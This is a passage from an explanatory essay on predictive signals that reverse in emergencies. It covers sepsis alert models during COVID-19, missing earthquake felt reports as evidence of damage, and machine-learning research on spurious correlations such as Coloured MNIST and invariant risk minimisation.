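*Accuracy of automated computer-aided risk scoring systems* tested a different sepsis score, which ranked a COVID-19 patient above another emergency admission 73% of the time. Sepsis scores can evidently respond to COVID-19, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it.

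To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know which patients had sepsis, both with and without alerts, before and after COVID-19 arrived. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each period, with 100 alerts before and 210 after, and 12 of the first 100 alerts were for patients with bacterial sepsis. If 25 of the 210 later alerts were too, the alerts are about as reliable as before and the rise in alerts reflects a real rise in sepsis. If only 12 were, the alerts are about half as reliable. The signal would be inverted only if sepsis were more common among the 790 patients without alerts than among the 210 with them. With 12 cases among the 210, that would take at least 46 cases among the 790.

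Hospital records could supply the results of blood cultures and COVID-19 tests. Doctors would also have to review a sample of charts, because a patient without a blood culture might otherwise be counted as free of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues had only the number of alerts, so they documented a shift in the model's output but not an inversion.

The departure of elective patients in spring 2020 would probably have made the score less accurate even if COVID-19 had looked nothing like sepsis, because elective patients were easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the new version's AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients with sepsis are harder to pick out when nearly everyone is ill. Malcom reports a similar pattern between hospitals for the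 older version, which did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

### Scores that depend on doctors' suspicions

Changes in doctors' behaviour could have raised the scores too. Orders for antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate tests reflect what doctors suspect, as test orders did in the pneumonia data. If a hospital starts ordering the same tests for everyone with a fever, a model that uses such orders may give higher scores to patients who are no sicker than before. Finlayson and colleagues warn of this effect in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. The 24-hospital study did not examine orders, so it can't show how much they contributed.

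Kamran and colleagues measured how much the original model depended on information that arrived after clinicians had recognised sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders.

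| Scores included | AUC, Epic model | AUC, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Up to that point, the Epic model had flagged only one case in five. The simple model's score also fell, by 0.09, so some of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 reflects how little data exists early in a stay. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that it relied more on what doctors were doing. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that some of the Epic model's inputs probably encode clinicians' suspicion unintentionally.

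An AUC of 0.47 means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the others. This apparent inversion is probably a result of the method. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours of admission, so they had little time to reach a high score before the first order. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who never had such an order were scored until they left, so they had many more chances to reach a high score.

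The new version depends less on these orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in performance before culture or antibiotic orders under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance before treatment did not significantly degrade. The training definition also counts only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so neither result can show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss altogether.

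### Could a low score mean neglect?

A sepsis score could be lower because nobody had time to place an order, just as a pneumonia patient's predicted risk would be lower if nobody had time to perform a blood test. Suppose a deteriorating patient's vital signs contribute 4 points and a blood culture order adds 3. Normally the total is 7 and an alert appears. If the doctor is too busy to order the culture, the same patient scores only 4 and no alert appears.

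This is an inference, since none of the Epic studies compared low scores on overloaded and well-staffed wards, and alerts rose overall in the 24 hospitals. Even if overload does lower some scores, the signal would invert only if low-scoring patients on those wards had sepsis more often than high-scoring ones. Researchers could test the inference by comparing low-scoring patients by the number of patients per nurse and the time since their vital signs were last recorded.

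A related gap does appear in the data on the new version. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases arose within that hour without a blood count, so these patients had no reliable score before they met the criteria. The researchers attribute the variation partly to how quickly each hospital can draw blood and run the test. The gap would probably widen if a laboratory were under strain. Hospitals could display the age of the latest vital signs and blood tests beside each score, so that staff can tell whether a low score is based on old measurements.

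### Alert volume as a monitor

A hospital can count its alerts every day without waiting for a diagnosis. In the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had between 863 and 983 alerts a day. Two weeks after the first case, the count was only 6% above the top of that range, but the share of patients with alerts had risen to 15%, from an earlier peak of 9.6%. The share therefore gave the clearer early warning, although the count is a better measure of the work that alerts create.

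A hospital can't use either number to tell a real surge from a failing model. In the invented hospital, there are 210 alerts whether 25 of those patients have sepsis or only 12. Reviewing enough charts would settle the question. If the share of correct alerts has halved from 12% to 6%, a sample of 100 would contain about six true alerts instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 400 would contain about 24 instead of 48, a convincing difference. The 24 hospitals averaged 57 alerts each per day in the third week after the first case, so one hospital would need about a week to collect 400. At ten minutes a chart, the review would take 67 hours of clinicians' time when they had the least to spare.

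### Who may pause a model, and what patients lose

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 hospitalisation, its governing committee for clinical AI paused the alerts without waiting for accuracy data. Nurses had reported alerts rising to "levels that felt untenable", as Singh put it in the University of Michigan account. Their reports were good evidence about workload but could not show that the alerts were false. Workload can justify a pause by itself, because even a correct alert does not help a patient if nobody has time to respond.

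Finlayson and colleagues recommend that frontline staff report when a model disagrees with their clinical judgment, and that a committee with both medical and technical expertise monitor the model and decide how to respond. Depending on the cause, the committee could temporarily deactivate the model or retrain it. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that hospitals using such alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. A committee could reasonably pause alerts because of workload alone and require accuracy data before restoring them. The hospital can collect that data during the pause if the software keeps calculating scores in the background. It apparently did at Michigan, since Kamran and colleagues had scores up to December 2020.

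Muting is a less drastic option, but it can make the alerts less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and the mute then suppresses a later, useful one.

Turning off the original model probably did little harm to patients. In the ten and a half months of Michigan's earlier test, the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. Finding them would have meant responding to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 38 for each such patient. At pre-pandemic rates, a pause would have affected roughly four patients a week at most, because some alerts would have come too late or not changed treatment.

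Some weak evidence suggests that sepsis alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They caution that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another system, TREWS, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. However, staff may respond late because they are overloaded, and overload could itself raise the death rate.

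Pausing the alerts would probably do more harm with the new version, which identifies more cases before clinicians act. In another epidemic, a hospital using it would have good reason to try a higher threshold before pausing all alerts, or to keep them on only in the emergency department, where they are most accurate.

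## Missing reports from the worst-hit places after earthquakes

After an earthquake, a town may send no reports because its people are digging neighbours out of the rubble. Some seismologists therefore treat missing reports as a possible sign of severe damage. Similarly, a sepsis score may be low because nobody had time to place an order.

A *felt report* is a description of shaking by someone who experienced it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced its paper questionnaires in 1999 with an online survey called "Did You Feel It?" The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) collects reports through its websites and an app, LastQuake. Users choose one of 12 cartoons that show increasingly severe shaking and damage, so they can answer without reading. Each cartoon corresponds to a level of *intensity*, which describes an earthquake's effects at one place, unlike magnitude, which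 describes the size of the earthquake itself.

More reports usually mean stronger shaking, because more people feel a stronger earthquake and have more reason to find out what happened. Kong, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Felt Reports using the MyShake smartphone app*, found that the number of reports from Californian earthquakes rose with magnitude, but also with the number of people living nearby. Population also affected the Chinese searches for the word "earthquake" that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied in *Rapid Learning of Earthquake Felt Area and Intensity Distribution*. A map of the raw searches highlighted big cities, so they trained a neural network to weight each search by features such as its timing and the surrounding population.

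The Californian data contained no shaking above intensity 5 on a ten-level scale, so they can't show whether the number of reports keeps rising where buildings collapse.

### Finding witnesses through their website visits

EMSC can locate witnesses before they report anything, because many people who feel an earthquake immediately visit its website. *Flash sourcing, or rapid detection and characterization of earthquake effects* (Bossu, Gilles and colleagues, 2011) describes software that counts, every second, the visitors who have loaded a page in the last minute but were not active in the 30 minutes before that. If the count exceeds its recent average by more than 40, the software registers a possible earthquake. Between January 2009 and May 2011 it detected 63 earthquakes, with a median delay of 88 seconds. It also raised two false alarms, both after television programmes mentioned the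 site.

The software then estimates each visitor's location from their internet address. For each place, it compares the number of visitors since the earthquake with the average for the same weekday and hour over the previous four weeks. It maps where people felt the shaking by marking the places with a statistically significant increase. The map uses only the first five minutes of visits.

Website visitors from a town are evidence against widespread damage there, because severe damage would probably have cut its power or internet connections, but a few buildings may still have collapsed. An absence of visitors is weaker evidence, and Bossu, Gilles and colleagues treat it only as an indication of possible damage. In their example, no visitors came from the area around the epicentre after a magnitude 5.4 earthquake near Kraljevo, Serbia, in November 2010, yet the damage there was light. People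 may have been seeing to their safety before going online.

### The silence after the 2019 Albanian earthquake

A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near the Albanian port of Durres at 3:54 a.m. on 26 November 2019, killing 51 people and injuring about 600. In *Rapid Public Information and Situational Awareness*, Bossu, Fallou and colleagues (2020) reconstructed what EMSC could tell from its app. A surge in app launches revealed the earthquake after 73 seconds. Within eight minutes, the lack of activity near the epicentre suggested there might be damage. The first geolocated photographs of damaged and collapsed buildings arrived after 60 to 70 minutes and confirmed the damage.

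EMSC therefore had a warning from the silence almost an hour before the photographs. The silence was unusually informative for an earthquake in the middle of the night, because EMSC had more reason than on an ordinary night to expect reports from the area. An earthquake in September had raised the number of LastQuake users in Albania from 2,800 to 25,000, nearly 1% of the population. Two foreshocks, 67 and 35 minutes before the main earthquake, had woken many people and prompted them to leave their homes.

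One correct warning does not show how reliable the method is. Bossu, Fallou and colleagues do not report how many launches they would have expected near the epicentre, or how often similar gaps appear after harmless earthquakes.

### Rating an earthquake from its first 50 reports

In 2023, the seismologist Henning Lilienkamp and his colleagues published a model that uses felt reports to estimate whether an earthquake has had a high impact. They set a low threshold, counting an earthquake as high-impact if it destroyed at least one building, damaged at least 50, killed at least two people or caused any documented financial loss.

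The model needs 50 reports and uses only the first 50. From these it calculates two numbers, the average reported intensity and the average distance of the reports from their central point. Strong shaking over a wide area suggests a high impact. The researchers estimated how often each combination of the two numbers occurs in 254 past high-impact earthquakes and 1,994 low-impact ones, then applied Bayes' theorem:

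P(high impact | reports) = P(reports | high impact) × P(high impact) / P(reports)

The model is best at giving reassurance. It assigned a probability below 1% to 39% of the low-impact earthquakes and to none of the high-impact ones, although these were the same earthquakes the researchers had used to build it. They also applied it to 11 earthquakes from 2022:

| Earthquake | Recorded impact | Estimated probability of high impact |
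|---|---|---|
| Croatia | None | Below 0.01 |
| California | 1 building damaged | 0.02 |
| France/Germany | 22 buildings damaged | 0.07 |
| Sumatra | 11 deaths, 103 buildings destroyed | 0.11 |
| Nepal | 3 buildings destroyed, 475 damaged | 0.12 |
| Chile | None | 0.13 |
| Armenia | 80 buildings damaged | 0.28 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1 death, 350 buildings damaged | 0.28 |
| Iran | About 75 buildings destroyed | 0.33 |
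| Afghanistan | 1,150 deaths, 3,000 buildings destroyed | 0.41 |
| Japan | 4 deaths | 0.68 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the model would have flagged only one of the seven high-impact earthquakes. A threshold of 0.1 would have flagged all seven, with one false alarm in Chile, but it is easy to find a good threshold once the outcomes are known.

The model's hardest test came on 6 February 2023, when two large earthquakes struck southern Türkiye within hours of each other. After the first, which had a magnitude of 7.8, the first 50 reports took about four and a half minutes to arrive, and there were 1,232 after ten minutes, according to *Crowdsourced reports via app can quickly identify an earthquake’s impact*, published by GFZ, the research centre where Lilienkamp worked. The Seismological Society of America's *Crowdsourced reports can quickly identify an earthquake's impact* (2023) gives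 the same figures.

The model gave this earthquake a 68% probability of high impact and the second one, of magnitude 7.5, 51%. Both were correctly above 50%, but Lilienkamp did not consider them fully satisfactory for one of the deadliest disasters of the century. The model had also given 68% to the Japanese earthquake that killed four people.

This is partly because high-impact earthquakes are rare in the data (254 of 2,248, or 11%). To raise the probability from 11% to 68%, the reports had to be about 17 times as likely after a high-impact earthquake as after a low-impact one. The reports were therefore stronger evidence than one would infer from the 68% alone.

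The first 50 reports hardly covered the worst-hit area, a pattern that seismologists call the *doughnut effect*, and this lowered the average intensity. Few reports came from Syria, Iraq and Jordan, which probably also made the affected area look smaller. More reports would not have fully solved the problem, because the gap in the worst-hit area was still visible when Lilienkamp plotted all the reports, especially for the second earthquake.

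The model has no input for missing reports, so it cannot detect the gap they leave. It may compensate a little, because some of the past high-impact earthquakes in its data presumably had gaps too. But it still treats 50 moderate reports from around a destroyed town much like 50 moderate reports from around an undamaged one. If too few people outside the gap have the app, the model produces no estimate. Only about 22% of the 2,746 earthquakes that people reported feeling in 2021 reached 50 reports.

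### Other reasons for silence

A place may send no reports for reasons other than damage. Zhu and colleagues excluded seven Chinese earthquakes because people near the epicentre had made fewer than ten searches in the first ten minutes. Six were in sparsely populated parts of Tibet. The seventh, of magnitude 6.4, struck near large towns but at a depth of 580 km, and the people above it felt no obvious shaking. A system that relied only on magnitude and a lack of reports might have sent rescuers to all seven.

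A ring of reports around the silent area would help rule out a deep earthquake as the explanation, because people in the middle would be unlikely to feel nothing while people on every side felt strong shaking. It would not rule out that the area is an uninhabited mountain range or a town where nobody has the app. About three quarters of LastQuake's reports come from Europe, so outside Europe a lack of reports is weaker evidence of severe damage. After the 2022 Sumatra earthquake, most reports came from Kuala Lumpur, about 400 km away in Malaysia. Few came from Sumatra, where 11 people had died, and the model gave the earthquake only an 11% probability of high impact. After an earthquake in Nepal that year, there was a gap in reports across the border because LastQuake is inaccessible in China.

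The time of day also matters. Two earthquakes struck near Patras, Greece, less than four minutes apart at about 2:46 one morning in January 2010, and each produced its own surge of visitors to EMSC's website. Bossu, Gilles and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the first was worth getting out of bed for. If so, few visits in the first minutes after an earthquake at night could mean that people felt it but stayed in bed.

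Power failures are harder to exclude because they cut off witnesses as suddenly as collapsing buildings do. EMSC's website receives a signal from each visitor's browser every 30 seconds, so EMSC can detect when many visits from one place end at once. The researchers had hoped to use this to find severe damage within 30 seconds of an earthquake. But the method also picked up a power failure in Chile on 14 March 2010, when open visits from Santiago fell from 147 to 101. That 31% drop was close to the estimated 27% of the city's population who had lost power. No one could tell from the visitor numbers whether any buildings had fallen.

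### How many reports should a town have sent?

A count of zero reports is informative only if there was good reason to expect more. The useful baseline is the number of reports a town would send after strong shaking if its people were unhurt and its networks were working. EMSC's four-week average measures normal traffic instead. At 3 a.m. on an ordinary night, a small town may send no visitors in five minutes, and an earthquake cannot reduce that number.

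In an example with invented numbers, strong shaking hits at 3 a.m. in a town with 1,000 app users and a village with 50. In past earthquakes, 4% of users reported strong shaking within ten minutes during the day, and 2% did at night. The expected number of reports is therefore 20 from the town and one from the village, but neither place sends any.

If users respond independently, the chance of receiving no reports is about one in 500 million (e^−20) for the town and 37% (e^−1) for the village. Chance can therefore explain the village's silence but not the town's.

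To get from silence to damage, the other explanations need probabilities too. Suppose that, judging from the shaking, each place has a 10% chance of severe damage, a 1% chance of an outage without severe damage, and an 89% chance of neither. Severe damage silences a place 60% of the time, and an outage always does. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

- **Town:** 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.01 + almost 0) = 86% chance of severe damage
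- **Village:** 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.37) = 15% chance of severe damage

On a map without a baseline, the two places would look identical. If the town had sent reports, the estimated chance that it was severely damaged would have fallen from 10% to about 4%.

The result for the town depends heavily on the outage figure. Earthquakes often cut power without destroying many buildings, so 1% may be far too low. At 10%, the town's chance of severe damage falls from 86% to 38%, which still justifies calling the local fire station but not announcing that the town is severely damaged. Information from the power company could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how many people have the app.

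### Phone signals and social media posts

Recent work avoids some of these problems by using data that phones send automatically. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Population Distribution and Perceived Impact Area*, studied the earthquake that killed 126 people in Dingri County, Tibet, on 7 January 2025. Many Chinese apps regularly record the locations of phones and the base stations and Wi-Fi hotspots around them. For each small area, the researchers compared the count after the earthquake, N, with the average over the previous two hours, K:

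change = (N − K) / K × 100%

Within 50 km of the epicentre, the counts fell during the first half hour. Between 50 and 100 km away, they surged within five minutes as people contacted each other and looked for news. The areas where counts fell closely matched those where the intensity reached VIII or more, and the researchers conclude that the method could identify the worst-hit places within 30 minutes.

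This is better evidence of an inversion than the Albanian case because it compares places where activity rose with places where it fell in the same earthquake, and damage was worse where it fell. However, the evidence comes from only one earthquake, analysed afterwards. The fall could also reflect power cuts, broken base stations or people leaving, which call for different responses.

The two-hour baseline can also hide a drop in phone activity. The earthquake struck just after sunrise, and activity had been climbing since 8:30 as people got up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area averaged 200 phones over the previous two hours and would have reached 260 by 9:15 on a normal day. If the earthquake leaves 208, the formula gives a rise of 4%, even though the area is 20% below its normal level for that time. The dataset included the same time on the previous morning, which would probably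 have been a fairer comparison.

*Portability of semantic and spatial–temporal machine learning methods to analyse social media* compared clusters of social media posts after the Amatrice earthquake in Italy with a USGS map of ground shaking. The clusters coincided with the strongest shaking, so there were more posts where damage was likely. This is consistent with an early silence from the worst-hit places if people near the epicentre post later, once they are safe, or if rescuers and journalists post from there. Posts collected over a longer period can therefore show where the damage was, even if posts from the first ten minutes cannot.

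Newer methods use the content of posts as well as their number. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal, Multilingual, and Multidimensional Pipeline for Fine-grained Crowdsourcing Earthquake Damage Evaluation*, used three AI models to estimate intensity from the text and pictures in posts about two earthquakes. They compared each city's average estimate with reports to Did You Feel It? For the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, the best model's correlation was 0.78. For the 2021 Fukushima earthquake in Japan, two models reached 0.47 and the third only 0.04.

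Even a perfect correlation would leave out cities with no posts, because they have no average to compare. The comparison data also come from volunteers, so both sources could miss the same destroyed town.

Posts are also hard to locate. Li (2026), in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens*, notes that few carry exact coordinates, so researchers usually infer the place from the text or the user's profile. If someone in the capital writes that they cannot reach their parents in a village, software may place the post in the village. The map would then show activity there even though nobody in the village had posted, whereas a person reading the post would recognise it as a sign of trouble.

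### Using a reversal that everyone expects

EMSC's analysts treat missing reports as a reason to look more closely, whereas navigation software could rate an evacuated road as fast, and a hospital model counted a test that nobody had ordered as a sign of health. The analysts can do this because they expected the reversal and have a separate way to tell when it may apply. Seismic stations usually locate an earthquake within a few to 20 minutes, which shows whether a silent town is near the epicentre. This gives the analysts a measurement of R, in the regime formula, that does not depend on anyone in the town having a working phone.

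The reversed signal can be useful without being right every time. Checking a mistaken suspicion takes only a phone call or a look at a satellite image, whereas missing a destroyed town leaves it without help until somebody manages to report the damage. In Albania, the lack of reports suggested where damage might be, and photographs then confirmed it. Images with known locations also confirmed collapsed buildings in Türkiye within the first few hours, according to the SCOR Foundation for Science's *Social Media, Citizen Seismology and Reducing Earthquake Risk*, although the disaster there was obvious from the beginning and nobody needed missing reports as a clue.

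Lilienkamp and his colleagues suggest a traffic-light system in which a low score would mean that decision-makers need to take no further action. It would be safer to withhold the green light whenever few or no reports come from an area where the baseline predicts many. This would delay reassurance after some harmless earthquakes, especially at night, and it would not help places with too few users for missing reports to be noticeable. For those places, a centre would still need shaking estimates and population maps. Li, Xia and colleagues warn that rescue teams may otherwise go disproportionately to cities, where information is clearer, while remote areas with broken roads and phone lines wait.

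## Testing before deployment by reversing the correlation on purpose

Seismologists expect the worst-hit towns to fall silent, so they can plan for it. Most developers don't know which of their model's signals could reverse, so they need a test to find out before anyone relies on the model. The usual test scores the model on a *held-out sample*, a random part of the data that developers set aside before training. It can't reveal a reversal because the sample comes from the same source as the training data, so a signal that is reliable in one is just as reliable in the other.

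A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the score a more precise estimate of the model's average accuracy under the old mix of regimes. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue that shuffling the data before splitting it destroys useful evidence. Their example is MNIST, a popular set of images of handwritten digits, whose creators shuffled handwriting collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test images had similar mixes of writers. Holding out a whole writer, hospital or month is a tougher test, because a signal may work in one place and fail in another, but it can reveal an inversion only if the held-out source contains one.

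### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which the reversal is certain. They made it from MNIST in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label of each image with a probability of 25%, so that the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red if its label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the opposite colour for some images. The share with the opposite colour is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

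Red therefore usually means 1 in training and 0 in the test, which is an inversion. The digit is equally informative throughout.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |
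| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

If the two training environments are the same size, colour matches the label 85% of the time. When colour and digit disagree, colour is more likely to match the label, so the most accurate rule for the training environments ignores the digit. On a held-out sample from these environments, that rule would score 85%, compared with 75% for a rule based on the digit, but in the test environment it would score 10%.

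The standard model scored 17.1%, well below chance, which indicates a reversal. If colour had merely become random, a model that followed it would have scored about 50%.

The dataset could be considered rigged because its creators made colour more reliable than the digit. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used a version in which the digit always determines the label, and the misleading cue is a single added number that stands for a background colour. When they completely reversed the cue in the test, accuracy still fell steadily as they strengthened the cue's correlation with the label in training, so a model can evidently depend on a cue it doesn't need.

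*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how a model comes to rely on a cue. Early in training, the model uses the cue to get most examples right. Its error on those examples is then so small that they provide little pressure to learn anything else, and the model may memorise the few examples for which the cue is wrong.

### Invariant risk minimisation

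Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), is to find features that have the same relation to the label in every training environment. In Coloured MNIST, the correct log-odds weight for colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so any single weight is too high for the first or too low for the second. The correct weight for the digit is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both.

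The practical version of IRM turns this difference into a penalty. Let R be the model's average error in one environment, and multiply all of the model's outputs by a number w. Training then minimises

Σ [R + λ × (slope of R as w changes, at w = 1)²], summed over the training environments.

If making the model more or less confident would lower its error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and training adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to ordinary accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, IRM lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy in the training environments and gained about 50 in the test environment.

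IRM can reject colour only because colour's reliability varied between the training environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, one weight would have suited both and the penalty would not have discouraged its use. This limitation is serious for emergencies because, in a city with no fire on record, empty roads look safer in every month of data, so the penalty would not discourage a model from using that signal.

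Later experiments were also less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a different set of coloured digits, in which each label had two colours. When the two colours appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other, IRM did no better than standard training, while a model that saw only greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried variants of Coloured MNIST in which colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. The practical version of IRM failed more visibly on these variants than on the usual Coloured MNIST.

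Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent IRM, later compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose between the models it produces. Choosing is difficult when a correlation might reverse, because testing on held-out data from the training environments favours the models that use colour most.

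*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) started with three Coloured MNIST training environments, two with the usual correlation and one with the reverse. Adding another with the usual correlation left accuracy in the worst environment far below the typical level, but adding a second reversed environment instead nearly closed the gap. This is a practical remedy, but only for a reversal that somebody has already seen or imagined.

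Newer methods have produced larger gains on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained *generative classifiers*, which learn what examples of each class look like and then use Bayes' theorem to work out which class best explains a new one. Such a model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning after it has found a convenient cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 32.2% with standard training to 79.4%. On a dataset of online comments, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

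Li and colleagues suggest that their method favours whichever features agree with the label most consistently. That helps when the real feature is more consistent than the misleading cue, but in Coloured MNIST the reverse is true, so the method would probably favour colour. *Distributionally robust* methods, which train for a range of plausible new conditions, show a similar pattern. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also uses a few unlabelled examples from the new conditions. It improved on standard training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds but only 6.6 on Coloured MNIST.

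### Does better ordinary accuracy bring better accuracy after a shift?

Special tests would matter much less if the most accurate model on ordinary data were also the most accurate after a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) present strong evidence that it often is. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and scored each on ordinary and shifted data. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy on ordinary data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years.

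Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. Among models with 95% accuracy on hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, 100 times each, with different random seeds and training lengths. Among models from the same network, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features. They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of the five other datasets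 they tested.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only one training length. The plot then showed models with similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital, as an earlier study had reported. The team warns that developers who choose a model by its ordinary accuracy, or use that accuracy to decide when to stop training, may discard the models that would do best after a shift.

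Wrong training labels are one possible reason why models that do better on ordinary data can do worse after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, added random errors to the labels in a version of Coloured MNIST and trained each model until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. With few errors, higher accuracy on ordinary data went with higher accuracy after the shift, but with many errors it went with lower accuracy. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details of the image, and its predictions then change when those details change.

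The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images, in which the region was a misleading cue for the type of object. The two accuracies were again negatively related when the models had memorised wrong labels. The relation was positive with clean labels and weakly positive when the researchers stopped short of full memorisation, so the cue alone was not enough to make it negative.

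More data can make this worse. If 10% of labels are wrong, a model has to memorise 100 errors in a set of 1,000 images and 10,000 in a set of 100,000. In simulations with wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift. Their noise levels were high, with up to half of the satellite labels wrong, so the results show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

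The size of the shift explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share s of the Coloured MNIST images and follows the digit on the rest. Its accuracy in the training environments is 75% + 10s, so models that use colour more score higher. If colour later matches the label only 10% of the time, accuracy becomes 75% − 65s, and each point gained in training corresponds to a loss of 6.5 points after the shift. But if colour still matches 80% of the time, accuracy is 75% + 5s, and the models that rely most on colour score highest on both tests even though the correlation has weakened. A shift in this example exposes the problem only if it makes colour less reliable than the digit.

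Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make this criticism of many popular benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, and show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. The two were strongly correlated in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. Those benchmarks may therefore be good tests of ordinary variation, such as a new camera or a later year, but give no evidence about how a model performs under a reversal.

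Even when a test set contains reversals, its average accuracy can hide their effect. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on ordinary data, and a shifted test set has 600 images on which a cue misleads and 400 on which it helps. A gets 360 of the misleading images and 280 of the helpful ones right, or 64% overall. B gets 330 and 360 right, or 69% overall, even though it is less accurate than A on the misleading images, which make up 60% of the set.

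*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in widely used benchmarks. The method searches a shifted test set for groups of images on which models that are more accurate on ordinary data tend to be less accurate. Some of these groups contained more than half of the set. A search for bad groups will tend to find some, so it matters that these were large and that their images had something recognisable in common.

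The positive results offer little reassurance to a developer worried about emergencies, because Miller and colleagues studied many shifts but did not reverse a signal on purpose. A benchmark is useful to this developer if its shift resembles the one they fear. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the developer's problem.

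### Finding examples that contradict the cue

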